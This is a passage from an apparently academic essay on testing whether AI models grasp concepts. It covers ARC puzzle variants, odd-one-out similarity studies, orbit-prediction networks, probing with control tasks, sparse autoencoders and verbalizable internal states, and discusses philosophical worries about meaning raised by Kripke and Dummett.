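The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, they passed all five on between 1% and 8%. Requiring five passes explains part of the drop, since a solver who passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. But the extra tasks also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 did worst on the usual task, more than 20 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, but about as well as Claude on the five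 extra tasks.

The researchers mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort and didn't compare them with people on the extra tasks. They had only checked that at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried each new puzzle could solve it in the usual way.

They also gave the model each task in a new conversation, so it had to infer the rule from the examples each time. If its program and its judgements conflicted, it may have inferred different rules in different conversations rather than failed to apply a rule it had grasped.

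Some apparent mistakes may have been consistent with the model's other answers. The researchers looked at cases in which a model got one task wrong but had written a program that worked for all the original examples. On the public puzzles, the wrong answer agreed with the model's program about a fifth of the time. In at least some of these cases, the model had probably found a rule that fitted every example but differed from the official rule elsewhere.

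This is a practical version of Kripke's problem about plus and quus. In one ARC puzzle, every example is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row, and the position of that cell determines the row's new colour. Two existing programs generate further examples. One keeps to three-by-three grids, while the other makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions and chooses the colour by which region contains the grey cell. Both rules fit the original examples. When the researchers tested the models' programs on the broader kind of example across the puzzle set, only about 3% passed. They reasonably concluded that a solver couldn't be expected to infer the broader rules, and used the narrower examples for the main test.

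Programs marked all the answers in *PotARCin*, but people decided which rule those programs should apply. For each new puzzle, a team member other than its designer checked at least 50 generated examples against the intended rule. The researchers warn that a pair of grids marked wrong might still follow another rule that fits the examples.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models could apply a rule repeatedly. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the ConceptARC concepts, each with ten test grids, and compared models whose parameters are publicly available. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids but got all ten right on only 23% of the puzzles.

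With an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would have got all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. So it probably had a reliable rule for some of them. On others it may have found only part of the rule or made mistakes applying it, and we can't tell which from the scores.

The same model solved 83% of the grids for *center* but only 33% for *count*. Many of the counting puzzles required the solver to show the number as coloured stripes on top of the original grid, whereas the older puzzles usually had a separate bar. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that this format may have made the task harder. If so, the low score may partly reflect trouble drawing stripes.

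A program generated these puzzles, but people designed its parts and decided which combinations expressed each concept. People also reviewed every puzzle and corrected the 6% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator, given the list of 16 concepts, picked the intended one for about 97% of the puzzles. That is good evidence that people can recognise the concept in a puzzle, though a solver might still solve it without using the concept.

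### Familiar problems in a new form

If a model has memorised answers or got used to the usual form of a problem, changing the form should lower its score. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols, so that every 3 became @ and every 4 became #. They ran GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, twice on each version, using both the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and the harder ARC-AGI-2.

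| Puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77% and 81% | 63% and 67% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23% and 23% | 17% and 13% |

The digits only stand for colours, so a solver who relied on the shapes and their arrangement should have done equally well with symbols. The researchers concluded that training on ARC puzzles had adapted the model too closely to the usual digits. That is likely, but rows of symbols may also be harder for the model to process, because it may divide them into tokens less regularly. The model still solved about two thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so it can't have relied entirely on remembered answers in the usual form.

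Earlier work on letter-string analogies compared AI models with people. In a typical problem, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver must say what "ijk" should change to. Beger and colleagues recount that one study found GPT-3 to be as accurate as people on such problems, but that later studies found variations that lowered the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 without affecting people's. Since people did just as well on the variations, it is less likely that these were simply harder.

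Writing new problems also guards against memorised answers. The models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. The models may have seen some of the old puzzles in training, but the new puzzles may also be harder. The models ranked in roughly the same order on both sets, which fits either explanation.

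Testers who alter a problem use their own understanding of it to decide which changes leave it essentially the same. Replacing every 3 with @ doesn't affect a puzzle about colours, but it would ruin an addition problem. Once the testers have judged that the right answer is unchanged apart from its symbols, they can reuse the old answer key.

### When the failure comes from the test

Beger and colleagues found that performance on the same puzzles could overstate or understate competence, the underlying ability. With text, the models produced some correct grids using rules unrelated to the intended concepts. With images, they often stated the intended rule but couldn't produce the grid. Gemini gave the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but a correct grid for only 5.8%, even though it could use Python. For o3, the figures were 40% and 29%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid,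 which would make an answer wrong even if they understood the rule.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from the ARC Prize organisation, also depend heavily on the test conditions. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and goals by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves, while the other also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

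OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had reported a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tripled its score when OpenAI kept its reasoning and condensed its conversations. In one game, it solved all six levels, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. This is a developer's account of its own product, but it fits the later results for Astra.

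These differences make it easy to compare models unfairly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. With the other harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting off.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence about the rule a system follows than a single correct grid. The system has to act on its idea of the rules and see what happens, so a wrong guess about them is more likely to lead to failure. But a score doesn't show whether the system thinks of the game as its designers do. It might predict the result of every move correctly by tracking the positions of individual cells, without treating any group of them as an object. The designers use their own concepts when they make up the rules and decide what counts as winning.

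It is also unclear whose competence the score measures. A person who had to play from her own written notes, with no memory of the previous move, would probably do worse too, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't understand the game. If we want to know whether a system can work out the rules, it seems fair to let it remember what it has tried. We should then credit the ability to the model and its harness together, because we haven't shown that the model could work out the rules alone.

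Testers could use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure. To make the excuse convincing, they should identify a specific obstacle, remove it without giving away the answer, and show that the system then succeeds. OpenAI's experiment comes close to this, because it changed how the model kept track of its work without telling it the rules of the games. Nobody has run a similar test on the models that could define Pareto optimality but couldn't construct the required table. Testers could drop the ban on repeated numbers, or ask for a smaller table, and see whether the models still fail.

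## Behavioural tests that try to do without an answer key

When people mark a model's answers, they rely on their own grasp of the concept. Letting models mark their own answers, as in part of the Potemkin study, removes the human marker but can show only that a model contradicts itself. Other researchers have asked questions that have no right answer, taught models new words or rules, or studied what models assume when they learn something new. These tests all still depend on the tester's judgement, but less than an exam does.

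### Choosing the odd one out

Suppose someone sees pictures of an almond, a walnut and a spoon and has to pick the odd one out. Most people would probably pick the spoon, but picking the walnut because of its wrinkles wouldn't be a mistake. Whether people pair two objects also depends on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, which has more in common with milk.

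In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to two models that are now old. ChatGPT-3.5 read a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw pictures. The 1,854 objects allow about 1.06 billion sets of three, so the researchers collected only 4.7 million choices from each model, to match an existing collection of choices by 12,340 people.

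They then looked for a simple pattern behind the choices. They gave every object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and a computer adjusted the lists until they predicted the choices as well as possible. If xᵢ is the list for object *i*, the similarity of two objects is xᵢ·xⱼ, which we get by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The probability that the chooser picks object *k* as the odd one out is

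exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

For example, if the almond and the walnut both have the list (2, 0) and the spoon has (0.5, 2), the two nuts have a similarity of 4 to each other and 1 to the spoon. The formula gives the spoon a 91% chance of being the odd one out. A penalty on large numbers pushes most of the numbers in each list to zero, so each object scores highly on only a few positions, which the researchers call dimensions.

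They kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that an earlier study had found for people. On held-out sets, these predicted 57% of ChatGPT-3.5's choices, 63% of Gemini's and 64% of people's. Guessing would get a third right, so the models' choices were far from arbitrary. The best possible scores were about 65%, 74% and 67%, because neither the models nor the people always gave the same answer to the same question.

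These calculations require no knowledge of what the objects are, and would come out the same if each object had a serial number instead of a name. But the result is a table with 66 columns and no headings. To name each column, ten of the researchers looked at the objects that scored highest on it and wrote labels of one or two words. The lead authors then settled on a label such as "animal-related" or "food-related". The researchers could recognise a column as animal-related only because they had the concept *animal*. They also had a later version of Gemini suggest labels, but its grasp of concepts is also in question.

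Naming a dimension also means choosing between concepts that fit equally well. Du and colleagues acknowledge that each dimension covers several attributes and that they offer one interpretation of each dimension. They rated six of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and nine of Gemini's as hard to interpret, compared with four of people's. These dimensions may be noise or a mixture of several properties. They might also follow a property for which nobody has a concept, but this method could not reveal it, because the researchers could label a dimension only with concepts they already had.

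The models' dimensions can be compared directly with people's without naming them. About half of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions (31 of 66) and almost two thirds of Gemini's (42) correlated fairly strongly with a human one. ChatGPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colour, whereas people had them for red, white and black. However, ChatGPT-3.5 was given general descriptions of each kind of object, and its choices came closer to people's when the researchers described the particular pictures.

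Such comparisons use people's choices in place of a key. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) explicitly counts a model's choice as correct if it matches a person's. But people often disagree, and *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from their level of agreement that no method could match more than about 68% of individual choices. A high score shows that a model groups things as people tend to, but a model could grasp the concept *animal* and still prefer to group things by where they are found.

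The grouping may also depend on the question. According to *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people's similarity judgements are consistent whether they list features, rate pairs or choose between three objects. GPT-3's choices between three objects closely matched people's, but its answers were much less consistent across the different tasks. If newer models have the same weakness, a set of dimensions may describe how a model does one task rather than how it represents almonds in general.

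Even a perfectly stable pattern of similarities doesn't determine what the pattern is about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that comparing how items cluster in different systems can reveal deep similarities between the systems. But a pattern with two close pairs fits an almond, a walnut, a spoon and a fork, and also fits a crow, a raven, a bus and a tram. An accidental match is much less likely with 1,854 objects. Still, we know that a row of the table concerns almonds only because the researchers put the word "almond" or a picture of one into the question.

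### New words and new rules

A model has read "square" in many sentences and could have memorised what people say about squares. An invented word avoids this problem. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes adding new words to a model's vocabulary and using examples to train the list of numbers that represents each word. One word stood for short responses, another for "numerical" responses, and a third for "likely" ones, meaning text with a high probability. When requests used the third word, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 28% when they included a few examples instead.

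Short responses also tend to be likely, so the model might have learned from its examples to give short responses rather than likely ones. The researchers checked this by asking for responses that were both likely and numerical, and only 4% of these were short. This is good evidence against that misinterpretation, but they had to think of it first. They also had to decide what counted as short, numerical or likely. Although the word was new to the model, the concept was already familiar to the experimenters and probably to the model too.

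Some rules need very little judgement to check. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) gave models lists of words with the same first letter, for 25 letters of the alphabet. Each word was a single token, so the models did not receive its letters separately. They still raised the probability of further words with that first letter more than the probability of other words. A program can score this test without any information about what the words mean. But a person chose the rule, and other rules can fit the same list. For example, "bat", "bear" and "bison" are all animals, so "fox" could reasonably continue the list, but a model that predicted it would be marked wrong.

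*Nothing from Something* (2026) comes closer to testing for a concept that the model lacks. The researchers trained small models, built like GPT-2, on arithmetic without zero and then gave them problems that required it. The models struggled with these, although earlier training on ordinary language helped. To mark the answer to a problem such as 5 − 5, the researchers needed the concept *zero* themselves. Even if a model had invented its own symbol, they would have needed the concept to work out whether the model used that symbol as we use "0".

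### What a model assumes when it learns something new

In the seventeenth century the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This allowed him to predict where the planets would be, but didn't explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained it by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also learn the force law that explains them.

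They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 means no error at all. The researchers then tested what it had learned as follows:

1. They chose a reference theory and used it to assign a state to every orbit. In Newton's theory, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
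2. They made up 100 small learning tasks in which the right answer depended only on the state. Each task had 100 examples.
3. They trained a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. They gave all the copies the same new orbits and checked whether orbits in similar states received similar answers, and orbits in different states different ones.
5. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that received the state directly.

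A few examples never determine the answer to a new case, so every learner must rely on assumptions, which researchers call its inductive bias. If the network had organised its knowledge of orbits around masses, positions and velocities, it should have extended the tasks much as the oracle did. Instead, the copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

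A further experiment concerned force itself. The researchers trained the network on examples of the correct force and had a program search for a short formula that fitted its answers to new cases. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time. One made the force proportional to

[sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂),

and another to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. The same search found Newton's law in the oracle's answers for all five samples, so the method could have found it in the network's.

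Evans thought we had little reason to credit a rat with beliefs about poison if all it could do with what it had learned was avoid the food. The orbit test checks for a similar limitation. The network could use what it had learned to continue an orbit, but it could not use it to work out a force after a little further training.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the size of the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But they hadn't told the models that the numbers were forces, so a model might know Newton's law and still fail to see that it applied.

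The test needs its reference theory at almost every step. Newton's theory supplied the states, the correct forces, and the formula that the researchers hoped to find. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only a theory that somebody has specified. They also trained networks on the board game Othello, which did badly when the reference theory was the full position of the pieces. The researchers then guessed that the networks might treat positions that allowed the same moves as alike. On a scale where 1 means always telling different positions apart, one network scored 0.63 for positions that allowed different moves and 0.46 for positions that allowed the same ones. These scores support the guess, but the researchers had to come up with it themselves.

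A network can do poorly on the main test and still have learned something relevant. The same Othello network did no better on it than one with no training on the game. When the researchers taught both to judge which colour had more pieces on the board, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. But across the different types of network, better results on the test tended to go with better learning of such tasks.

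Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that the further training can destroy what it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the force experiment, first leaving the network unchanged and calculating forces from its activations with a simple formula. The results had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces in unfamiliar solar systems. After they retrained the whole network, its answers had a correlation of only 0.05. All the stars in the retraining examples had the same mass, and the network lost information about speed and distance.

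Retraining can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues describe a network that was poor at predicting simulated supernovas. Energy estimates from its activations were wrong by 140% on average before retraining and by 18% after. The network had probably learned about energy during the test.

These results weaken the conclusion that the orbit network contained nothing like Newton's law. They don't show that it used the information about force to predict orbits, since a researcher may be able to calculate something from a network's activations that the network doesn't use. They also don't overturn the finding that it failed to use that information when it learned from a few examples, which was what Vafa and colleagues set out to test.

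The network may also have organised its knowledge around a different theory. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained their own networks on simpler orbits. When a network could use the last 100 positions, they could calculate the measurements of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two positions, they could calculate the force almost perfectly, but the ellipse less well. The networks that could use 100 positions also made better long-range predictions.

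A network that fails a test for Newton's concepts might therefore pass one for Kepler's. Both theories fit the same orbits, just as *square* and *four-sided figure with four axes of symmetry* fit the same shapes. To tell the theories apart, we need to ask about something other than the planet's next position. Liu and colleagues concede that their method also requires researchers to know in advance what to look for.

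### Using a concept to score and using it to explain

Testers rely on the concepts they are testing for in all these tests, but that doesn't make the tests circular. An examiner has to know Spanish to mark a Spanish exam, and her knowledge lets her recognise right answers without guaranteeing that the candidate will give any. Vafa and colleagues used the concept *force* to prepare the examples, build the oracle and judge the formulas, and the network still failed.

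Circularity becomes a problem when we use a concept to explain what it is to grasp that concept. Suppose we say that a pupil grasps *square* because she judges that figures are square when they are. She must already have the concept to make that judgement, so we have assumed what we set out to explain. Dummett made this objection to modest theories of meaning, but it didn't apply to describing the figures in front of her as square.

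So an answer key can list which figures are squares without circularity. A problem arises if a researcher claims that grasping *square* simply consists in answering such questions correctly. A model's "yes" is correct only if it is an answer to the question whether the figure is a square. Testers who want evidence of grasp can reasonably assume that it is, but a theory of what grasp consists in would have to explain what makes it one. McDowell doubted that anyone could explain this from a record that leaves out meaning.

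Using a concept to score limits testers to the concepts they already have. A tester who had never heard of Newton could not have set the force test, and might have concluded from the near-perfect orbits that there was nothing more to learn about planets. Similarly, if one of the dimensions that Du and colleagues found hard to interpret follows a property for which people have no concept, nobody can yet write a test for it.

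### Whether regularities can settle which concept it is

To explain grasp, a researcher would have to start from regularities she could describe without saying what anything meant. Some are surprisingly informative. Suppose a model trained without zero starts using a new symbol *s*, and adding *s* to any number leaves it unchanged. Only one number behaves like this, because if *s* and *t* both did, then s = s + t = t. We could therefore identify *s* as zero from this pattern alone.

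But this works only if "+" stands for addition. Kripke's "quus" gives the same results as "plus" for numbers below 57, so zero leaves all of those numbers unchanged whichever of the two "+" stands for. We could test larger numbers, but never all of them. We can therefore use the regularity to identify one concept only if we already know the other. Connections with things outside the system also help, since a picture of an almond can tie a row of numbers to almonds, but they can't separate concepts that apply to exactly the same things.

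Vafa and colleagues start from the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result with a similar lesson. Roughly, if any function at all could have produced the examples, no learning method is better on average than any other at extending them. A few correct forces fit Newton's law, the formula with nested sines, and endless others. A learner's inductive bias favours some of these over the rest, and researchers can measure it without attributing thoughts to the learner. Inductive bias is one of the best kinds of meaning-free evidence about which concept a system has, because it covers how the system extends its examples to new cases as well as how it handles familiar ones.

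Kripke's point about adding machines applies here too, because knowing how a system will continue doesn't tell us how it ought to continue. The researchers called the network's formulas nonsensical because they had given it examples of forces and wanted more forces. If we ignore what they wanted, we could say that the network correctly calculated some other quantity that nobody has a use for. We wouldn't take that suggestion seriously about a physics student, because she means to calculate the force and would accept correction from a teacher or a measurement. To reject it for a network, we would have to show that something in the network, or in how people use it, makes force the right standard for its answers.

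Meaning-free regularities are therefore better at ruling out concepts than at showing which one a system has. A model that calls every rhombus "square" isn't using the word to mean squares, unless it is making a mistake, and we can often check for mistakes by changing the question. If the orbit network had extended all 100 tasks as the oracle did, that would have been strong evidence that it had Newton's concepts and not just Kepler's. But we would still have been choosing between theories that physicists had already thought of, and using their standard for what counted as an error.

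## Looking for concepts in a model's activations

Two models can produce the same answers in different ways, so it makes sense to look for the difference in their activations. But an activation is only a list of numbers, and researchers need a way to find out what those numbers represent, if anything.

### Training a probe

The simplest method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. For *square*, a researcher might give a model a thousand descriptions of figures, label each one "square" or "not square", and record one activation *h* for each description. A linear probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

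P(square | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A computer adjusts both until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A tilted square with the activation (2, 1) gets a total of 2, which gives an 88% probability of being a square. A rhombus with the activation (1, 3) gets −2, which gives 12%. The researcher then tries the probe on new figures.

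Even if the probe gets nearly all of these right, the model may not represent squares as squares, because the probe may have learned to recognise them itself. If we gave a large probe the corner points instead of the activations, it could learn to compare the sides and angles, and its success would not be evidence about any language model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them.

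To address this, they tested how well the same kind of probe could learn arbitrary labels. They first trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it the same in every sentence. If "tile" was given the label for past-tense verbs, the probe had to label it that way everywhere. These labels were unrelated to grammar, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

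| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe did very slightly better on the real labels, but it was so good at memorising that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and it lost almost no accuracy. Measuring selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because the first layer made it easier to identify the word.

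Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task looks nothing like language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. This doubt seems fair, because the probe has to identify the word from the activations before it can produce the memorised label.

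A control is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state occurred. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main comparison beat these controls. Someone testing for *square* could likewise shuffle labels among descriptions of equal length, in case the squares in her set had shorter descriptions.

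### Features found without labels

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid this limitation. The idea behind them is that a network can represent far more things than its activations have numbers, by giving each thing its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. An autoencoder tries to recover those directions. In the standard form, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) sets out, it turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, and then rebuilds the activation from *z*:

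z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the other quantities. Each entry in *z* shows how strongly one feature is active, and the matching column of W_dec gives that feature's direction. For example, if we ignore the constants, the activation (2, 1, 2) could be 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 0), with every other feature at zero. Training minimises

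‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises activity in the features, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* most active features.

This process requires no human labelling, but it produces tens of thousands of features without names. Researchers usually get the names from another language model. They show it the passages in which a feature is most active and ask it to describe what activates the feature. To check the description, they take further passages and mark words on which the feature is active in some, and words on which it is inactive in others. They then ask a model to use the description to pick out the correctly marked passages. The better the model does, the higher the description scores.

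Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a high score shows that a network has learned anything. They took language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The resulting networks were useless at predicting text, but when the researchers trained autoencoders on them and labelled 100 features from each, the labels often scored about as well as labels for the original models. The gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that kept the trained parameters but replaced each word's numbers at the input with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

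A random network can still do this well because it responds to the same word in much the same way each time. One feature in an untrained network was active for "papers". Its label mentioned academic papers and court documents, but one of the passages that activated it most was about abrasive papers for sanding. The feature was responding to the word rather than the concept in its label. A feature for the word "square" could likewise score well with a label about shapes if most of the passages were about shapes rather than town squares.

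Heap and colleagues found that some features in the later layers of trained models were active for many different words and still fitted their labels, so they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in these models. Such features were much rarer in the random networks, but the average score hid this difference. A researcher who thinks she has found a feature for squares should therefore try passages that describe a square without using the word, and passages that use the word for something else.

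Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether features are useful in practice. If features correspond to concepts that a model uses, a probe built from a few well-chosen features should learn faster than one trained on the whole activation. They tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper had printed a headline on its front page. For each task, they trained a probe on up to 128 features, chosen because their activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

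Adding these probes to a researcher's ordinary ones made the results slightly worse on average when there were plenty of examples. It didn't help on average when examples were scarce, when nearly all had the same answer, or when some labels were wrong. The probes also often did worse than ordinary ones when the material changed. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the researchers then changed the language. Of the eight features that best separated the original examples, one had a label about mentions of living rooms, but another had a label about materials for scientific experiments.

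These results weaken the claim that autoencoders reveal a model's own concepts, but they don't refute it, because people chose all 113 tasks and the model may not use the concepts those tasks test. For example, if a model sorts headlines in a way unrelated to front pages, a feature that captured its sorting perfectly wouldn't help identify front-page headlines. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent list of a language model's concepts to check the features against.

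### Patterns across many concepts

Looking for one feature at a time may also be a mistake if concepts depend on their relations to one another. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* examines these relations in the open-weight model LLaMA3-70B and 66 others. The researchers gave each model a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and then a new description and an arrow. After "Earth's natural satellite", for instance, the model should produce "moon". For each of the 1,854 objects in Du and colleagues' odd-one-out experiment, they recorded the activation at the final arrow in the second-to-last layer.

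LLaMA3-70B produced the right word for 80% of the descriptions after one example and for 89% after 24. To test whether it was just matching descriptions to words, the researchers sometimes included the description they were about to ask about, paired with a random word or string of letters. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly ignored the misleading one and gave the right word.

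Next they calculated how similar the activations were for every pair of objects, and checked whether the pattern of similarities changed with the examples in the prompt. The pattern after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and the pattern after 24 had a correlation of 0.97. So the pattern stayed much the same whichever examples the prompt contained. Models whose patterns were closer to LLaMA3-70B's also tended to do better on other tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. But larger models with more training tended to have closer patterns too, so the pattern itself may not explain the better scores.

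The pattern resembled people's judgements in several ways. The researchers could use it to put 91% of the objects they tested into the right human category, such as animals or food. They could also predict people's ratings of objects on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82. The pattern was less successful at predicting which object people would pick as the odd one out, with 52% correct when the highest achievable score was about 68%. The errors were worst where people had relied on colour or texture. The activations also helped to predict brain activity in three people looking at pictures of the objects, although the model had learned only from text.

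The researchers interpret their results using conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's content comes from its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking, not from reference to the world. Their evidence on relations is much stronger than their evidence on role, since they concede that models may not use these activations when producing ordinary text. Similarity is also only one of many relations between concepts. *Square* may be close to *rhombus* in the pattern, but closeness is the same in both directions, so it doesn't capture that every square is a rhombus while some rhombuses are not squares, which someone who has the concept knows.

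### Internal states that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that are ready to affect a model's choice of words. They worked at Anthropic and mainly studied one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method starts with a small change to an activation *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text. They calculate how this would change the final layer at that position and at every later one, *t*′, and average the results over a thousand texts:

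J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply the step with which the model itself turns its last layer into a score for every token:

scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The highest-scoring tokens are those that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The researchers averaged over many texts to find a general readiness to use a word, rather than an effect specific to one sentence.

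One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the intermediate layers, the readings included "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activation with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They also asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English word "big" appeared in the readings, and replacing it with "long" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". The part of the activation read as an English word therefore did more than prepare the model to produce an English word.

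The model could also use the same state to answer different questions. Replacing the state for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its states for them may not line up with the tokens.

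This method can miss a great deal. In its basic form, it covers only concepts whose names are a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. A model can also use information that doesn't show up as a word. For example, Claude broke lines of text at about the right width, although no numbers appeared in the readings until the researchers asked how long a line was.

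A reading also doesn't guarantee that the model is using what the word stands for. When Claude was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared among the top readings whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer about which language the passage was in, and made it name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish after the replacement.

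These results also give a reason for caution about probes, because most of what a probe picks up may have rather little to do with how the model reaches its answer. For 90 questions like the one about the spider, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the unstated concept in the conventional way, from the average activations over prompts that implied it. They then split the probe's direction into a part that lined up with words and a remainder. The first part made up only about 10–15% of the direction, by variance, but replacing it changed the answer as expected in 61% of the trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 28%.

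### What makes it a feature for squares

Dummett asked what makes an inner representation a representation of one concept and not another. None of these methods answers that question by itself, because each depends on people who already have the concept. If a researcher mistakenly labels rhombuses as squares, she will get a probe for figures with four equal sides and call it a probe for squares. A language model that learned to describe things from people's writing names the autoencoder features, and the case of "papers" shows why someone has to check those names. In the reverse dictionary test, people wrote or checked the descriptions and decided which words counted as right.

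Gurnee and colleagues come closest to doing without such help, because their labels come from the model's own vocabulary. But each label is only a token, so if it is "square", a reader still has to work out whether it concerns shapes, numbers or town squares. The method links an internal state to a word but doesn't explain how the word is linked to a concept. This result probably fits the view of Dummett, who thought the explanation lay in the use of words.

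Researchers can rely on people's labels without circular reasoning, just as an examiner can use their own knowledge of Spanish to mark a Spanish exam. But a label can't make a feature represent squares, because the feature worked the same way before anyone named it.

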